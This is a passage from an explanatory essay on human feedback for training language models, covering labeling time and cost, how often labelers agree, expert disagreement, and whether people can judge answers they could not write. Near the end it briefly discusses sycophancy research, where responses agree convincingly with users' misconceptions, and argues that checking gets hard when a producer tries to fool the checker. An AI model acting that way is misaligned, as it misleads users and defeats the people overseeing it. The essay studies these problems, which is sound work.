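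The team's experiments on whole books are harder to interpret because the models trained with reinforcement learning also had much more data. Reinforcement learning clearly beat imitation for a model with 175 billion parameters, and by less for the smaller model. Even the best large model's summaries were much worse on average than human-written ones, although labelers rated over 5% of them 6 out of 7.

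### Longer answers and harder questions

Chatbot answers are now much longer than Wu and colleagues' summaries, and the questions are harder. Longer answers take more time to compare, because the rater has to read both, but they also take more time to write. Which increase is larger depends on the task.

Short dialogues are still quick to judge. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained labelers compare responses from a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, in conversations of three to five turns. Each choice took 56 to 57 seconds on average, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. Labelers then watched a replay of their own work and explained each choice aloud, which took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes. Choosing and explaining together took about as long as writing a summary did in Wu and colleagues' study.

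Labeling time varied more in a project at Skywork AI, where people checked preference data from many public sources. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. Labelers could use search engines and language models, and had to search the web when a pair needed fact-checking.

Comparisons took longest for hard questions with long answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) gave labelers a document, a deliberately difficult question about it, and two long answers. Choosing between the answers took 419 seconds, or about 7 minutes, and having labelers also mark the passages they liked or disliked raised this only to 455 seconds. The choice alone took longer than reading a book passage and writing a summary of it had taken in 2021.

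These three studies show that a comparison can take as long as writing a demonstration used to, but that doesn't mean writing is now quicker than comparing. A good answer to one of the difficult questions would probably have taken much longer than 7 minutes to write. None of the studies timed labelers writing answers to the same prompts, so they can't show how much time comparing still saves.

For long tasks, the closest thing to a direct test is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which evaluated models rather than training them. *GDPval* asked professionals in 44 occupations to set tasks from their own work and provide the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Other professionals then compared this work with a model's attempt without knowing which was which. On a set of 220 tasks, doing the work took 404 minutes on average and reviewing it took 109, so reviewing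 was 3.7 times as fast. At typical wages, the work cost $361 on average and the review cost $86.

The reviewing time is more reliable because software logged it, while the professionals reported their own working time. Other experts checked those reports, but nobody timed the work. The reviewers were also different people from the professionals who did the work. Still, the gap is large enough that judging is probably much quicker than producing for at least some work that takes hours.

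| Study | Material | Time per comparison | Time to produce the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Short chatbot dialogues | Just under 1 minute | Not timed |
| Liu and colleagues | Mixed pairs from public datasets | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | Not timed |
| Wu and colleagues | Summaries of book passages | 4 minutes, or 1.8 to 2.3 with shared reading | 6.5 minutes |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Long answers to hard questions about a document | 7 minutes | Not timed |
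| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professional work products | 109 minutes | 404 minutes, self-reported |

Much of this advantage disappears if the goal is a good piece of work rather than a label. Reviewers preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who reviews one attempt by GPT-5 and does the task from scratch if the attempt isn't good enough. If the attempt has a 39% chance of being good enough, the expert would finish only 1.12 times as fast as someone working without the model. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the expert would take longer than if they had worked alone.

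The review time also doesn't show whether the reviewer was right. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses the GDPval figures to work out how much time AI could save, and points out that they assume perfect review, although any review of limited length will miss something. Nobody counted the mistakes the reviewers missed, so we don't know whether 109 minutes was long enough.

### Splitting a fixed budget

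To decide which labels to pay for, a developer needs to know what each one costs and how much it improves the model. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this with over 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The tasks were summarization, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school math.

For each budget, from 100 to 20,000 examples, they allocated all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of it to demonstrations and the rest to comparisons. They trained on the demonstrations first, then usually applied direct preference optimization. They initially assumed that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same.

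With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixture usually included more comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons did about as well as 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. Extra demonstrations brought diminishing returns, as they had for Wu and colleagues, but here it became better to switch to comparisons after far fewer demonstrations. This may be because the models were newer, but the tasks and training methods also differed.

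Using no demonstrations worked badly, especially in math. Before any post-training, the model often answered a math problem with a word or a phrase instead of showing the steps. Direct preference optimization penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, so it had trouble teaching the model to write out a full solution. Weakening this penalty helped a little. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first raised performance on math by 15–20%. Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 of the model's answers and found that the demonstrations had taught it the expected format, which comparisons alone had not.

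They then dropped the assumption of equal cost. For human labels, they cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They describe a demonstration as costing one to two times as much as a comparison, but these figures work out to 0.75 to 1.5 times as much. Liu and colleagues put their own cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. These prices come from different tasks and suppliers, so they are a poor guide to how much cheaper comparing is on any one task. At a hypothetical wage of $20 an hour, Wu and colleagues' times would put the cost at $2.17 for a demonstration, $0.78 for a comparison with shared reading, and $2.33 for one of the 7-minute comparisons.

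Raghavendra and colleagues simulated cost ratios ranging from demonstrations being ten times as expensive as comparisons to comparisons being five times as expensive as demonstrations. At most of these ratios, it was better to spend more on comparisons after collecting some initial demonstrations. Demonstrations were the better choice only when the budget was small or when they were much cheaper than comparisons.

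Their data limits how far this applies to labelers. The summarization demonstrations were Reddit posters' own summaries, so they had the weakness that Wu and colleagues had set out to fix. GPT-4o produced the math data and judged the results for summarization and helpfulness. The team used existing or generated datasets throughout, whereas Meta had collected new comparisons as Llama 2 improved.

Demonstrations may also be much cheaper than comparisons more often than it sounds, because models can write them. GPT-4o wrote a math demonstration for about $0.0023. If a human comparison costs $0.67, a developer willing to train on model-written answers could buy about 290 of them for the same price. Even at $0.10 per comparison, the lowest of these estimates, the developer could buy more than 40. Comparing is faster than writing when people do both, but that matters less when a model does the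 writing.

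## Do labelers agree more when they compare, and does that last as models improve?

A quick label is of little use if it depends mainly on which labeler got the task, so developers also argued that comparing was more consistent. Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues claimed that people choose more consistently than they score. Touvron and colleagues thought people also choose more consistently than they write, but that is hard to test, so the evidence compares choosing with scoring.

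### Why choosing might be steadier than scoring

The idea is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a "law of comparative judgment" for measuring things that have no physical scale, such as the seriousness of crimes. In his model, an item gives a person an impression of its quality, and that impression varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. The person prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. If all impressions vary independently and by the same amount $\sigma$, then

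$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the typical values and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use has almost the same shape.

Comparing has an advantage over scoring because people use scales differently. Suppose a strict labeler gives the blunt warfarin answer 5 out of 7 and the friendly one 3, and a generous labeler gives them 7 and 5. They disagree on both scores but prefer the same answer. If a labeler scores every answer higher or lower by the same amount, that shift cancels out in a comparison. If the strict labeler had scored only the blunt answer and the generous one only the friendly answer, both answers would have received a 5, even though both labelers prefer the blunt one.

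Labelers can still disagree when they compare answers, because their impressions vary from moment to moment and they may have different ideas of what makes an answer good. Thurstone's formula also implies that choices get closer to coin tosses as the two items get closer in quality, however careful the labeler is.

### Testing scores against choices

Stiennon and colleagues cited earlier work to justify collecting comparisons instead of scores, but didn't test the choice themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested it in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 people on a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data in two ways. In one task, the labelers scored each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and chose A, B or neither. The same two people labeled each pair in both tasks, at different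 times.

When the two labelers chose between responses directly, they agreed on 59% of pairs. Dsouza and Kovatchev also derived choices from the scores by taking whichever response each labeler had scored higher, and these agreed on 54% of pairs. Given how often the labelers picked each option, random choices would agree about 36% of the time. If "neither" counts as compatible with A or B, agreement is higher for scoring, at 86% against 81% for choosing. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.40 for choosing and 0.38 for scoring. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choosing was easier or less ambiguous.

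The test was small, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a professional team with detailed guidelines might benefit more from comparing. The design also favored scoring somewhat, because each labeler scored both responses in a pair, and a strict or generous habit canceled out when the researchers compared the two scores. Comparing should help most when different people score different responses. Even so, kappa was 0.48 for the raw scores, where these habits don't cancel out, and 0.43 for how strongly labelers preferred one response. This is a reasonable case against assuming that comparisons are always more consistent, but it doesn't rule out an advantage in larger projects.

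### How often labelers agree

Labelers in the main datasets agree more often than the 50% that random choices would give, though agreement varies a lot with who is judging and what they are judging.

On the Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues used for training, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. On a subset of pairs, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the labelers weren't necessarily better judges than the researchers. OpenAI kept only labelers who matched the researchers often enough in a paid training process, which accounts for some of the 77%. The calculation also left out pairs where either person was indifferent, which probably raised the figure further.

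The InstructGPT labelers who agreed 72.6% of the time had passed a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group without a test, and its members agreed 77.3% of the time. High agreement therefore doesn't require screening, although the two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty.

Anthropic's early dialogue data had lower agreement. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that labelers and researchers agreed about 63% of the time on roughly 320 examples. The researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did worse on it than on the rest of the test data. But Anthropic had largely let labelers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. It selected them for their writing, not for agreement, and hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would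 make up for less careful checking. It didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

Agreement also depends on how the question is framed and on the type of task. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), labelers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. In *HREF* (2024), which collected four labels for each pair of responses, agreement averaged 67.0% and ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

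The last column below corrects these rates for chance, which makes them easier to compare. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Source | Who agreed | Agreement | Chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other, best of four | about 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with each other | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
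| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers with researchers | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labelers with each other | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened labelers with each other | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Labelers with researchers | about 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| *Safe RLHF* | Labelers with each other, one overall preference | 61.65% | 50% | 0.23 |

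The 60% agreement from Ziegler and colleagues is equivalent to about 73% on pairs, because their researchers chose among four responses, which makes agreeing by chance less likely. Most of the rates are about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, or lower.

An individual label can still be better than the agreement rate suggests. If all pairs were equally hard and labelers chose independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeler picked the more popular response about 84% of the time, and 63% agreement would mean about 75%. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and Gooding and Mansoor, who studied the same Reddit summaries, treat agreement as a measure of that difficulty. They give the example of choosing between painted imitations of the Mona Lisa. People will agree when one copy is plainly worse, but even careful people may split when the copies are equally good. A project could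 therefore raise its agreement rate by choosing easier pairs, but its labels would be less useful.

### Better models produce harder pairs

As a model improves, its responses to a prompt tend to differ less in quality, so fewer choices are obvious. In a project by Stiennon and colleagues, the best labelers agreed with researchers about 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a summary from the supervised model and one written by a person. The weakest labelers agreed with researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from one model trained with reinforcement learning. Skill explains only part of the gap, because agreement among the researchers themselves also fell, from about 80% on the easiest comparisons to about 65% on the hardest.

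Over the 14 weekly batches of comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2, the share of choices that labelers marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share marked "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that it became harder to choose between two equally good responses as the model improved.

Over those weeks, Meta also asked labelers to move from simple prompts to more complex ones, the average response grew from 159 tokens to 259, and new labelers joined as the weekly batch grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Any of these changes could have made labelers less sure, so the better model probably wasn't the only cause.

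Touvron and colleagues also measured how often their reward model for helpfulness predicted the labeler's choice on pairs held out of training.

| Labeler's rating of the chosen response | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 63.2% |

These figures measure a reward model's accuracy, not agreement between people. The paper reports that labelers agreed more on more distinct pairs, but it doesn't give a rate. Disagreement between labelers limits how accurate the model can be. If they split 55 to 45 on a pair, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match only 55% of the individual labels. The 54.7% could therefore mean that the model had learned little, or that labelers disagreed too much for any model to do much better. Meta tried three versions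 of the training loss, and accuracy on near ties stayed between 54.3% and 55.0%.

If the overall average of 63.2% counts every pair equally, at most about a third of the test pairs were the easy, "significantly better" kind, since a larger share would have raised the average.

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on distinct pairs matters most for improving the model. That seems right when such pairs are common, but less so as they become scarce. Anthropic's researchers found a similar decline in accuracy when they tested their reward model only on pairs in which both responses had high scores. They gave three possible reasons: telling good responses apart may take more ability, the training data had few very good responses, and two high-scoring responses are likely to have similar scores. They therefore expected diminishing returns from further training and proposed collecting new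 comparisons of the improved model's responses.

### What a near tie costs

Suppose a fraction $p$ of labelers would pick the better of two responses. How many labels does it take to show that the preference isn't just chance? With the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around the observed share excludes 50% when

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

With $p = 0.75$, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.1875 / 0.0625, or about 12 labels. With $p = 0.55$, it gives 3.84 × 0.2475 / 0.0025, or about 380. The number of labels rises so fast because the formula divides by the square of the gap between $p$ and 50%.

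| Labelers who pick the better response | How often two labelers agree | Labels needed | Chance that a majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 62.5% | about 12 | 84% |
| 65% | 54.5% | about 39 | 72% |
| 60% | 52% | about 92 | 65% |
| 55% | 50.5% | about 380 | 57% |

At the $0.67 per comparison that Raghavendra and colleagues cited, 12 labels cost about $8 and 380 cost about $255. These label counts are optimistic because they assume that the observed share equals the true one. In practice, samples of these sizes would pass the test only about half the time. To pass 80% of the time, a team would need about 30 labels in the easy case and 780 in the hard one.

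Lower agreement can cancel out the time that comparing saves. In OpenAI's project on book summaries, comparing was 2.8 times as fast as writing. But reaching the same certainty takes more than 30 times as many labels when labelers split 55% to 45% on a pair as when they split 75% to 25%.

This is hard to detect from the agreement rate. If 55% of labelers pick the better response on each pair, two labelers would agree 50.5% of the time, which is almost impossible to distinguish from random clicking without a very large sample. Collecting several labels per pair helps more when the pairs are easier. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single label. On a 55% pair, the majority of three would pick the better response only 57% of the time.

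Developers rarely need to settle an individual pair, though. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per pair, and a reward model combines weak evidence from thousands of similar pairs. The calculation applies more directly to evaluation. If labelers prefer a new version of a model 55% of the time, a team needs hundreds of comparisons to tell whether it is really better.

Projects also differ on whether to train on near ties. Anthropic dropped comparisons where the labeler marked the weakest preference. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels helped the reward model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing labelers with poor agreement didn't help either.

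A wrong label does little harm when the two responses are about equally good, but it matters much more when they only look equally good. A labeler who doesn't know about the interaction might judge the two warfarin answers nearly equal, differing only in tone and length, while a pharmacist would see a large difference.

### Do experts agree more?

Developers could hire subject experts. This should help when the right choice depends on facts that experts agree on, but it may not when their standards differ.

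In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes practicing with the scoring guide and discussing their differences, then separately scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

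The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses, rather than from differences between scorers or noise. A value of 1 would mean that the psychiatrists gave identical scores, and the researchers treated anything below 0.40 as poor. The values ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, which measured how clearly the response explained the limits of an AI. By this measure, only about 9% of the variation in the boundaries scores came from differences between the responses.

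Averaging the scores of all three psychiatrists raised the reliability for boundaries to 0.223. If additional psychiatrists disagreed as much as these three, it would take about 16 psychiatrists in total per response to reach 0.60, the usual threshold for good reliability.

The interviews afterwards explain much of the disagreement on boundaries. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few responses did, and Expert C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Expert C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that Expert A scored 4.

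The psychiatrists also had different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure if it made the person close the chat. Expert C emphasized the user's culture and circumstances.

Disagreement was greatest for responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations, closely followed by those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, and lowest for responses about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues emphasize suicide and self-harm, where a poor response could be fatal. The difference in average deviation between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but modest, at 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

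The study used scores rather than comparisons, which limits what we can conclude from it about RLHF. If Expert C marked every response two points lower than Expert A, the two would still make the same choices between pairs. Some of the disagreement on boundaries looks like this, and comparing would remove it. But comparing wouldn't remove the difference between Expert A's and Expert B's priorities, and they could easily choose differently between a cautious, cold reply and a warm, slightly riskier one.

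Three psychiatrists are also too few to represent their profession, let alone experts in general. Psychiatrists have long had trouble agreeing even on diagnoses. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of the profession's diagnostic manual in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 across diagnoses. Pharmacists asked whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin would probably agree far more often.

### Error or a difference in values?

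How a developer should handle disagreement depends on its cause. If one labeler missed something, more labels or better training can fix the problem, but if two labelers want different things from an answer, more labels only measure how many people hold each preference.

When OpenAI's researchers discussed summary comparisons with one another, their agreement reached about 95%, compared with 65% to 80% without discussion. This suggests that someone had often overlooked a detail or read the guidelines differently, though people may also give way in a discussion without changing their minds. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that the pairs labelers disagreed on when they scored were mostly not the ones they disagreed on when they chose, with an overlap of only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the disagreements had come from lasting differences in values, the same pairs should have divided the same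 people both times, so some of the disagreement was probably noise or came from the format of the task.

The psychiatrists' disagreement was much more regular. Expert A gave a higher score than Expert C in 52% of cases and a lower one in only 15%, and each could explain their standard. Jafari and colleagues argue that an average of such scores may match no clinician's judgment, and recommend training methods that preserve the disagreement.

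One of OpenAI's harder summary pairs shows how the two kinds of disagreement can mix. A woman wrote a post about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. Summary A covered more of the post but wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B was accurate but left out most of what mattered. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. A labeler who chose A without noticing the false statement made an error, while one who noticed it may have valued coverage more, but the label is the same in both cases. In its guidelines, OpenAI ranked capturing the essence of a post above accuracy but warned that labelers couldn't apply the ranking mechanically.

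Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, treat disagreement mainly as a problem of reliability. They object that ordinary training gives a 3–2 vote the same weight as a 5–0 vote. Their method assumes that each pair has a hidden true preference. It alternates between estimating these preferences from the labels and estimating how often each labeler matches them, until the estimates settle. It discards pairs classified as ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable labelers disagree. With equally reliable labelers, a 3–2 vote gets a consistency score of about 0.03 and a 5–0 vote gets 1. A remaining pair's weight never falls below one half, so contested pairs still influence the model. Huang and colleagues report better results than widely used methods.

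They describe the true preference as a statistical tool, not a single objectively correct answer. In practice, though, the method lowers the reliability score of anyone who often disagrees with the others. That makes sense for a careless labeler, but applied to the psychiatrists, it would also lower the score of whichever one agreed least often with the other two, however well that psychiatrist could defend their standard.

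Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to treat disagreement among labelers depends on why a developer is asking them. Labelers may be standing in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case themselves. They may be providing evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority over how the system behaves, as representatives of the public. High agreement is a reasonable test of labels when labelers stand in for designers or report facts, but not when they represent a population, because a divided population should produce divided labels.

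Coyne recommends splitting the labeling task into separate questions and handling each in the way that suits it. For the warfarin answers, a developer could ask pharmacists whether the advice is correct and treat disagreement as a reason to check. It could ask a broad group of patients which tone they prefer and keep a record of how their answers split. *Safe RLHF* offers some support for separate questions, since labelers agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They still disagreed on about three pairs in ten, and we can't tell from the agreement rates alone how many of those disagreements were mistakes.

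## Can people judge answers they could not have written?

If a developer sends the warfarin question to pharmacists, they could have written the answers they judge. As models improve, labelers will be able to do that less often. Leike and colleagues and the Llama 2 team thought that people could often still judge answers they could not have written. A simple statistical argument supports this view and requires surprisingly little of the labeler.

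### Choices only have to beat chance

Suppose the quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and measure quality in standard deviations from the model's average. If the model writes two responses, the better one is on average 0.56 above that average and the worse one 0.56 below it. The exact figure is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$. If a labeler picks the better response with probability $p$, the average quality of the chosen response is

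$$0.56\,p - 0.56\,(1-p) = (2p-1) \times 0.56$$

At $p = 0.75$ this gives 0.28, at $p = 0.5$ it gives 0, and below that the labeler makes things worse. The formula doesn't depend on how well the labeler writes, so someone who could never match even the model's poorer responses can still improve the model, as long as their choices are better than chance.

The formula assumes that labelers err as often when the gap in quality between two answers is wide as when it is narrow. In Thurstone's model, most errors fall on near ties, where a wrong choice matters little, and the gain becomes $\sin(\pi(p-\tfrac{1}{2}))/\sqrt{\pi}$.

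| How often the labeler picks the better response | Gain if errors are equally likely on every pair | Gain if most errors fall on near ties |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The gains can also add up over several rounds of training. If each round moved the model's average to the level of the chosen responses, four rounds at $p = 0.75$ would raise it by 1.13 standard deviations, even on the less favorable assumption. The model's average response would be better than 87% of the original model's responses. This assumes that $p$ and the spread of quality stay the same, which is optimistic because pairs from better models are harder to judge.

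In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this argument without human labelers. They took a public set of comparisons, removed responses from any model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better, and trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, probably because the model learned to imitate answers worse than its own. Direct preference optimization on the same preferred responses, each paired with a worse one, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

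That gain is small, but a larger experiment was more impressive. To train a model with 8 billion parameters, the team used responses from a 3-billion-parameter model as the preferred ones and responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. Nobody judged the responses, and the larger model's response is not always better. The trained model still matched the Tülu 3 model of the same size, whose developers had used GPT-4o to choose among responses from much stronger models.

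So a model can learn to do better than any of the examples it sees. But it can also take the preference in the labels too far. In another test, Geng and colleagues counted a response as better if it had more bold section headings. The model normally wrote about 6 per response. After training on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two, it wrote 81.

### Right nine times in ten and still harmful

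The argument fails if labelers make their mistakes on the pairs where the two responses differ most in quality. Suppose a labeler judges ten pairs. In nine of them, one response is better by 0.2 standard deviations and the labeler picks it, gaining 0.1 each time compared with choosing at random. The tenth is like the warfarin pair. The labeler picks the friendly answer, which is worse by 3 standard deviations, and loses 1.5 compared with choosing at random. The labeler is right 90% of the time, but the ten choices together are 0.6 standard deviations worse than random choices.

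A reward model can average out random labeling errors, but when many labelers err in the same direction, it learns their errors like any other preference. Collecting more labels only makes it learn those shared errors more precisely.

Whether people can judge better answers than they can write therefore depends on how often they are right and what they go by when they can't tell which answer is better.

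### Judging can take the same knowledge as writing

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that people often need the same skill to do something well and to recognize good work. People who scored in the bottom quarter on tests of humor, grammar and logic ranked at the 12th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 62nd.

Later critics, including Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller in 2002, argued that much of this pattern would appear even if poor performers had no special lack of insight. Test scores are partly luck, so the lowest scorers include some people who had a bad day, and most people rate themselves a little above average whatever their score. But this criticism is about how people rate themselves, and a labeler rates someone else's work. In one of the 1999 studies, participants also graded other people's grammar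 tests, which is closer to labeling. Those who had scored in the bottom quarter graded less accurately than those in the top quarter. This is not surprising, because judging whether a sentence is correct takes the same rule as writing a correct one.

Judging the warfarin answers likewise takes knowledge of the interaction, but looking it up would be enough. On other tasks, people can run a program they couldn't have written and see whether it works, or notice that an answer contradicts itself. So people can judge answers they couldn't have written when they can check them and have time to do so.

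John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that checking isn't generally easier than producing. He thinks it seems easier because people more often meet problems that are easy to check, since those are easier to outsource. He adds that checking becomes hard when the producer may be looking for something that fools the checker. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on backflips, replies that people can usefully delegate work without catching every error, and can send back anything too hard to check. He also thinks it is usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone points it out. Wentworth answers that people wouldn't notice flaws that are beyond them, so rarely seeing such flaws is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano's reply fits ordinary delegation better than comparisons, because a labeler usually has to pick one of two responses even when both are too hard to check, and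 often has nobody to point out the flaws.

### Experts' verdicts on answers with a known grade

Recent evidence on experts is discouraging, even for work they could have done themselves. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practicing lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, to judge work produced by Claude Opus 4.6. The 30 tasks included drafting counterarguments to a brief and revising a contract clause. The researchers prompted the model to write at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate, and used those levels to decide which work should be better.

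When the lawyers compared two pieces of work, they picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they scored work against an expert's rubric instead, the higher level came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. The researchers had deliberately kept the levels close together, and even GPT-5.4 picked the intended response in only 67% to 69% of neighboring pairs. Prompting for excellent work also doesn't guarantee better work, so 66.9% only approximates the lawyers' accuracy.

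The lawyers did much better as a group. They compared each pair of levels about 17 times per task, and the ranking from their combined choices had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended one. This is roughly what we would expect from the selection argument. If 17 lawyers are each right 67% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right more than 90% of the time.

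But the lawyers' mistakes may not have been independent, because the better response was usually also longer. To test this, the researchers rewrote the worse response in each pair to be either shorter or longer than the better one, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such pairs. The researchers estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' edge over chance was associated with length. Without that part, the lawyers' accuracy would fall from 66.9% to about 56%, and the gain in the selection formula would fall from 0.19 to 0.06.

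Yang and colleagues warn against treating the preference for longer responses entirely as bias, because good legal work covers exceptions and competing readings, which takes space. They also say that some of the lawyers' speed may have come from shortcuts such as favoring the longer response. The median comparison took under two minutes, a short time for judging two pieces of complex legal work.

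Fact-checking gave worse results. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had AI models write research reports on questions from PhD-level specialists, each of whom had published in the area they asked about. The specialists then checked individual claims from the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four fifths of those contained an error the researchers had planted, such as a misattributed citation or a reversal of cause and effect. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them for full pay.

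The specialists got 60.8% of the tests right. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%, if the scoring counted any rejection of a false claim as right. Under that scoring, the specialists would have caught between about half and three quarters of the planted errors. Checking one claim can take hours, and a report can contain hundreds of claims, so a labeler comparing two such reports would have to leave most of them unchecked.

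The specialists judged claims one at a time, and they might have found some errors more easily with a correct version next to the false one. They also did much better when AI systems found and presented evidence for them to rule on. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of this, which supports Christiano's point about confirming flaws.

### Answers that nobody in the room could have written

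Most of this evidence concerns people judging work in their own field. For harder material, expert checkers usually get help that ordinary labelers don't. For the benchmark *Hard2Verify* (2025), mathematical experts, most with advanced degrees, marked each step in models' solutions to difficult problems as correct or incorrect. They had the official solutions for reference, and each set of marks went through three rounds of review. The work took over 500 hours. The models tended to start correctly and go wrong after a few steps, so a labeler who read only the opening of a solution would often have misjudged it.

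*UQ* (2025) gave models questions that had no known answers, then asked experts or the people who had posed the questions to judge the answers that passed an automatic check. Answers to 144 questions passed, and people judged answers to 91 of those questions. Most of the answers were wrong, though reviewers accepted answers from OpenAI's o3-pro to at least four questions.

This comes closest to a direct test, because the people who posed the questions didn't know the answers and still judged most of the attempts inadequate. It suggests that people can reject bad answers to questions they couldn't answer well themselves. Accepting an answer is harder, because the judge has to rule out every flaw rather than find one, and raters comparing two answers usually can't reject both. The remaining 53 questions received no verdict, and nobody has a way to measure how often the verdicts were right.

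An older experiment, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested people without expert knowledge. Labelers compared two responses to a user who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. One response agreed convincingly with the user, and the other corrected the mistake and explained why it was wrong. Five labelers judged each pair without the internet or other fact-checking tools. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions, which were those that Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

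The responses in that experiment were unusually persuasive because the researchers used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. This was meant to imitate a very capable model that prefers to agree with people. The result is a better guide to what could go wrong with stronger models than to what labelers usually faced in 2023.

### What labelers reward when they can't tell

Labelers who can't tell which response is right can still see which one is longer. *RSI Arena* (2026) had people compare answers from different models, and the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. Across ten models, a model's rating had a correlation of 0.78 with the median length of its answers. Ratings also had a correlation of 0.73 with progress on benchmarks, so people weren't simply voting for length.

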